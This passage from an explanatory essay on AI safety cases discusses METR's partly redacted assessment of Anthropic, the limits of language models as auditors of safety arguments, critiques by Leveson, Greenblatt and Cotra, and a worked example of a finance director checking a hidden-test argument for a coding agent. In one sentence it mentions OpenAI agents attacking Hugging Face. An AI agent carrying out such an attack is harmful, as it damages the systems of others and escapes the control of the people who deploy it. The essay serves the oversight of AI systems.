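Outsiders can check less of the November work than its depth suggests. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI, but Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning, including the majority of the evidence that METR found most convincing. METR admitted that readers have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. It secured the right to disclose when redactions affected its findings, so readers at least know where they are relying on that judgement.

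### AI models as auditors

Developers have begun to use language models to check long safety arguments for flaws, which is slow work. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, of its misalignment assessment. In 2024, researchers had GPT-4 Turbo look for defeaters in assurance cases and found that it handled the notation well and could produce several kinds of argument. That is evidence of fluency, but an auditor also has to know which objections matter.

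Suppose a developer tests a model's judgement on 100 pairs of objections from past audits, where experts have already agreed which objection in each pair mattered more. The model picks the right one 60 times. Coin tosses would do at least that well only about 3% of the time, so the model probably has some judgement, but it still got 40 of the pairs wrong. If the developer tried five models and reported only the best, the score would mean less, because the best of five sets of coin tosses would reach 60 about 13% of the time.

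Asking more models does not necessarily help. If 11 judges were each right 60% of the time and made independent mistakes, a majority vote would be right about 75% of the time. Eleven copies of one model make many of the same mistakes, so taking a majority vote would improve accuracy much less.

An AI auditor is most useful when it finds a flaw. If it objects that a premise about ordinary invoices ignores those with two tax rates, a person can check the objection in minutes, however the model came up with it. If it finds nothing, the developer has only another failed search by a searcher of unknown skill. That result is even weaker evidence if the developer kept revising the argument until the model stopped objecting, because the revision process is also an optimizer and may have produced an argument that gets past that model without being sound.

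A developer can measure how well the auditing model finds flaws by planting some in old arguments and counting how many it catches. Where possible, the developer should also use a model from another company, because a model that reviews its own developer's safety case may share the faults that the case is about.

### Whether such arguments are worth making

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson warned in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that a person whose job is to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. She wanted engineers to look instead for ways the system could be dangerous.

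The Nimrod, a British military patrol plane, is an example of what she feared. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people preparing the Nimrod's safety case had widely assumed the plane was safe anyway because it had flown for some 30 years. The contractor had left many hazards unresolved without making this clear to its customer, and an independent adviser had not stopped the process, either of which would have mattered to anyone using the checklist.

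Others doubt that AI companies will make strong cases at all. Ryan Greenblatt argued this in a 2025 essay, *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases if timelines are short*. A high-assurance case would have to show that the risk is very low, not just that nobody has found a serious problem. METR's October verdict fits his prediction so far.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is too early to talk about verifying safety claims, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or refute, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Cotra works at METR but was giving a personal view. Cotra argues that outside investigators should therefore behave more like scientists, forming hypotheses about the risk, finding creative ways to test them, and publishing as much of the evidence as they can.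 Readers would still have to trust that the investigators were not lying, but they could judge the difficult questions for themselves. Readers could also judge the investigators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

Open evidence also has limits. Companies will redact trade secrets, and Cotra acknowledges that METR did not publish its prompts or code when it investigated the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face. Published results also don't show what a company infers from them.

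The defence of safety cases is that writing an argument down helps people find its errors. The outside reviewers of DeepMind's case could challenge the word "both" because it was on the page. METR could object to a survey of 16 people because Anthropic had stated what it inferred from the survey. Barrett and colleagues give another example, a 12-week exercise about an imaginary company whose robots work beside people. The team could not make a convincing case for using an AI coding agent as the company first proposed, so they added controls to the design and changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for more controls and evidence. This is modest support, because the company was fictional and one of the team had created the method, but a safety case ought to cause this kind of change.

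Leveson's objection is strongest against a case that only the developer writes and only its allies read. Paying a separate team to write the countercase addresses much of it. Cotra's objection is harder to answer, because a countercase is of little use when the evidence is missing. If a company cannot yet state a claim precisely enough for anyone to refute, it seems better to spend the money on experiments and publish the results. The coding company's claim is already precise enough, since it is about invoices and dollars.

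### Testing the person who decides

A sound audit doesn't help much if the person who accepts it doesn't understand it. Barrett and colleagues argue that a good safety case used to be evidence that somebody understood the system, because nobody could write one otherwise. Developers under time pressure can now generate much of the text with AI, so the document may be coherent even if nobody in the company could defend it.

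One proposal is for the decision-maker to write a Personal Understanding Statement, a small safety case for the claim "my understanding is sufficient to make this decision". It covers the safety argument, the system in its surroundings, the decision itself, and why they face this decision instead of another. For each, the decision-maker should be able to trace the reasoning, explain it in their own words, predict what would happen if something changed, raise plausible objections, and say how the case would need to change.

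Nobody can understand every technical detail. The decision-maker may defer to an expert, but has to say so and give reasons for trusting that person. They also list what they don't understand and note whether the decision depends on each item. If it does, they have to fill the gap, justify deferring to someone else, or decline to decide. They can leave the other gaps unfilled.

Barrett and colleagues also devised tests, such as defending the case without help from AI, or responding to plausible AI-generated text that contains a logical flaw. Nobody has taken the tests yet, so it isn't known whether they work. Writing the statements did make team members admit gaps in their understanding of a case they had helped build. In a large company, the chief executive might defer to the head of technology, who defers to the head of research, who defers to the safety engineers. Barrett and colleagues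 leave open how an executive could show that such a chain of trust is justified.

### The finance director's decision

The finance director tries the method on the repaired hidden-test argument. She defers to the engineers on how they separated the test machine from the agent, because outsiders have tried to open the files and failed. But her decision depends on the claim that at most 2.5% of billing tasks will end in a wrong program, so she needs to understand that claim herself. When she tries to explain the figure in her own words, she has to ask how many programs the engineers read.

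Suppose they read 200 passing programs and found two wrong. That is the 1% in the argument, but by the reasoning behind the rule of three, two errors in 200 are also compatible with a rate of about 3.1%. Half of the agent's programs pass, so about 1.6% of all its programs could pass and be wrong. The limit for each task then rises from 2.5% to nearly 8%. Over 40 tasks, the loss could average up to $8,000 from about three wrong programs, instead of $2,500 from one.

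The auditors had marked T1 as uncertain without giving this range, so she sends that part back. If the company can afford to lose $8,000, she can accept the audit now with 8% instead of 2.5%. Otherwise, she can have the engineers read another 800 programs, which would take about 133 hours at ten minutes each. If 1% of those are wrong too, the limit falls to about 4%.
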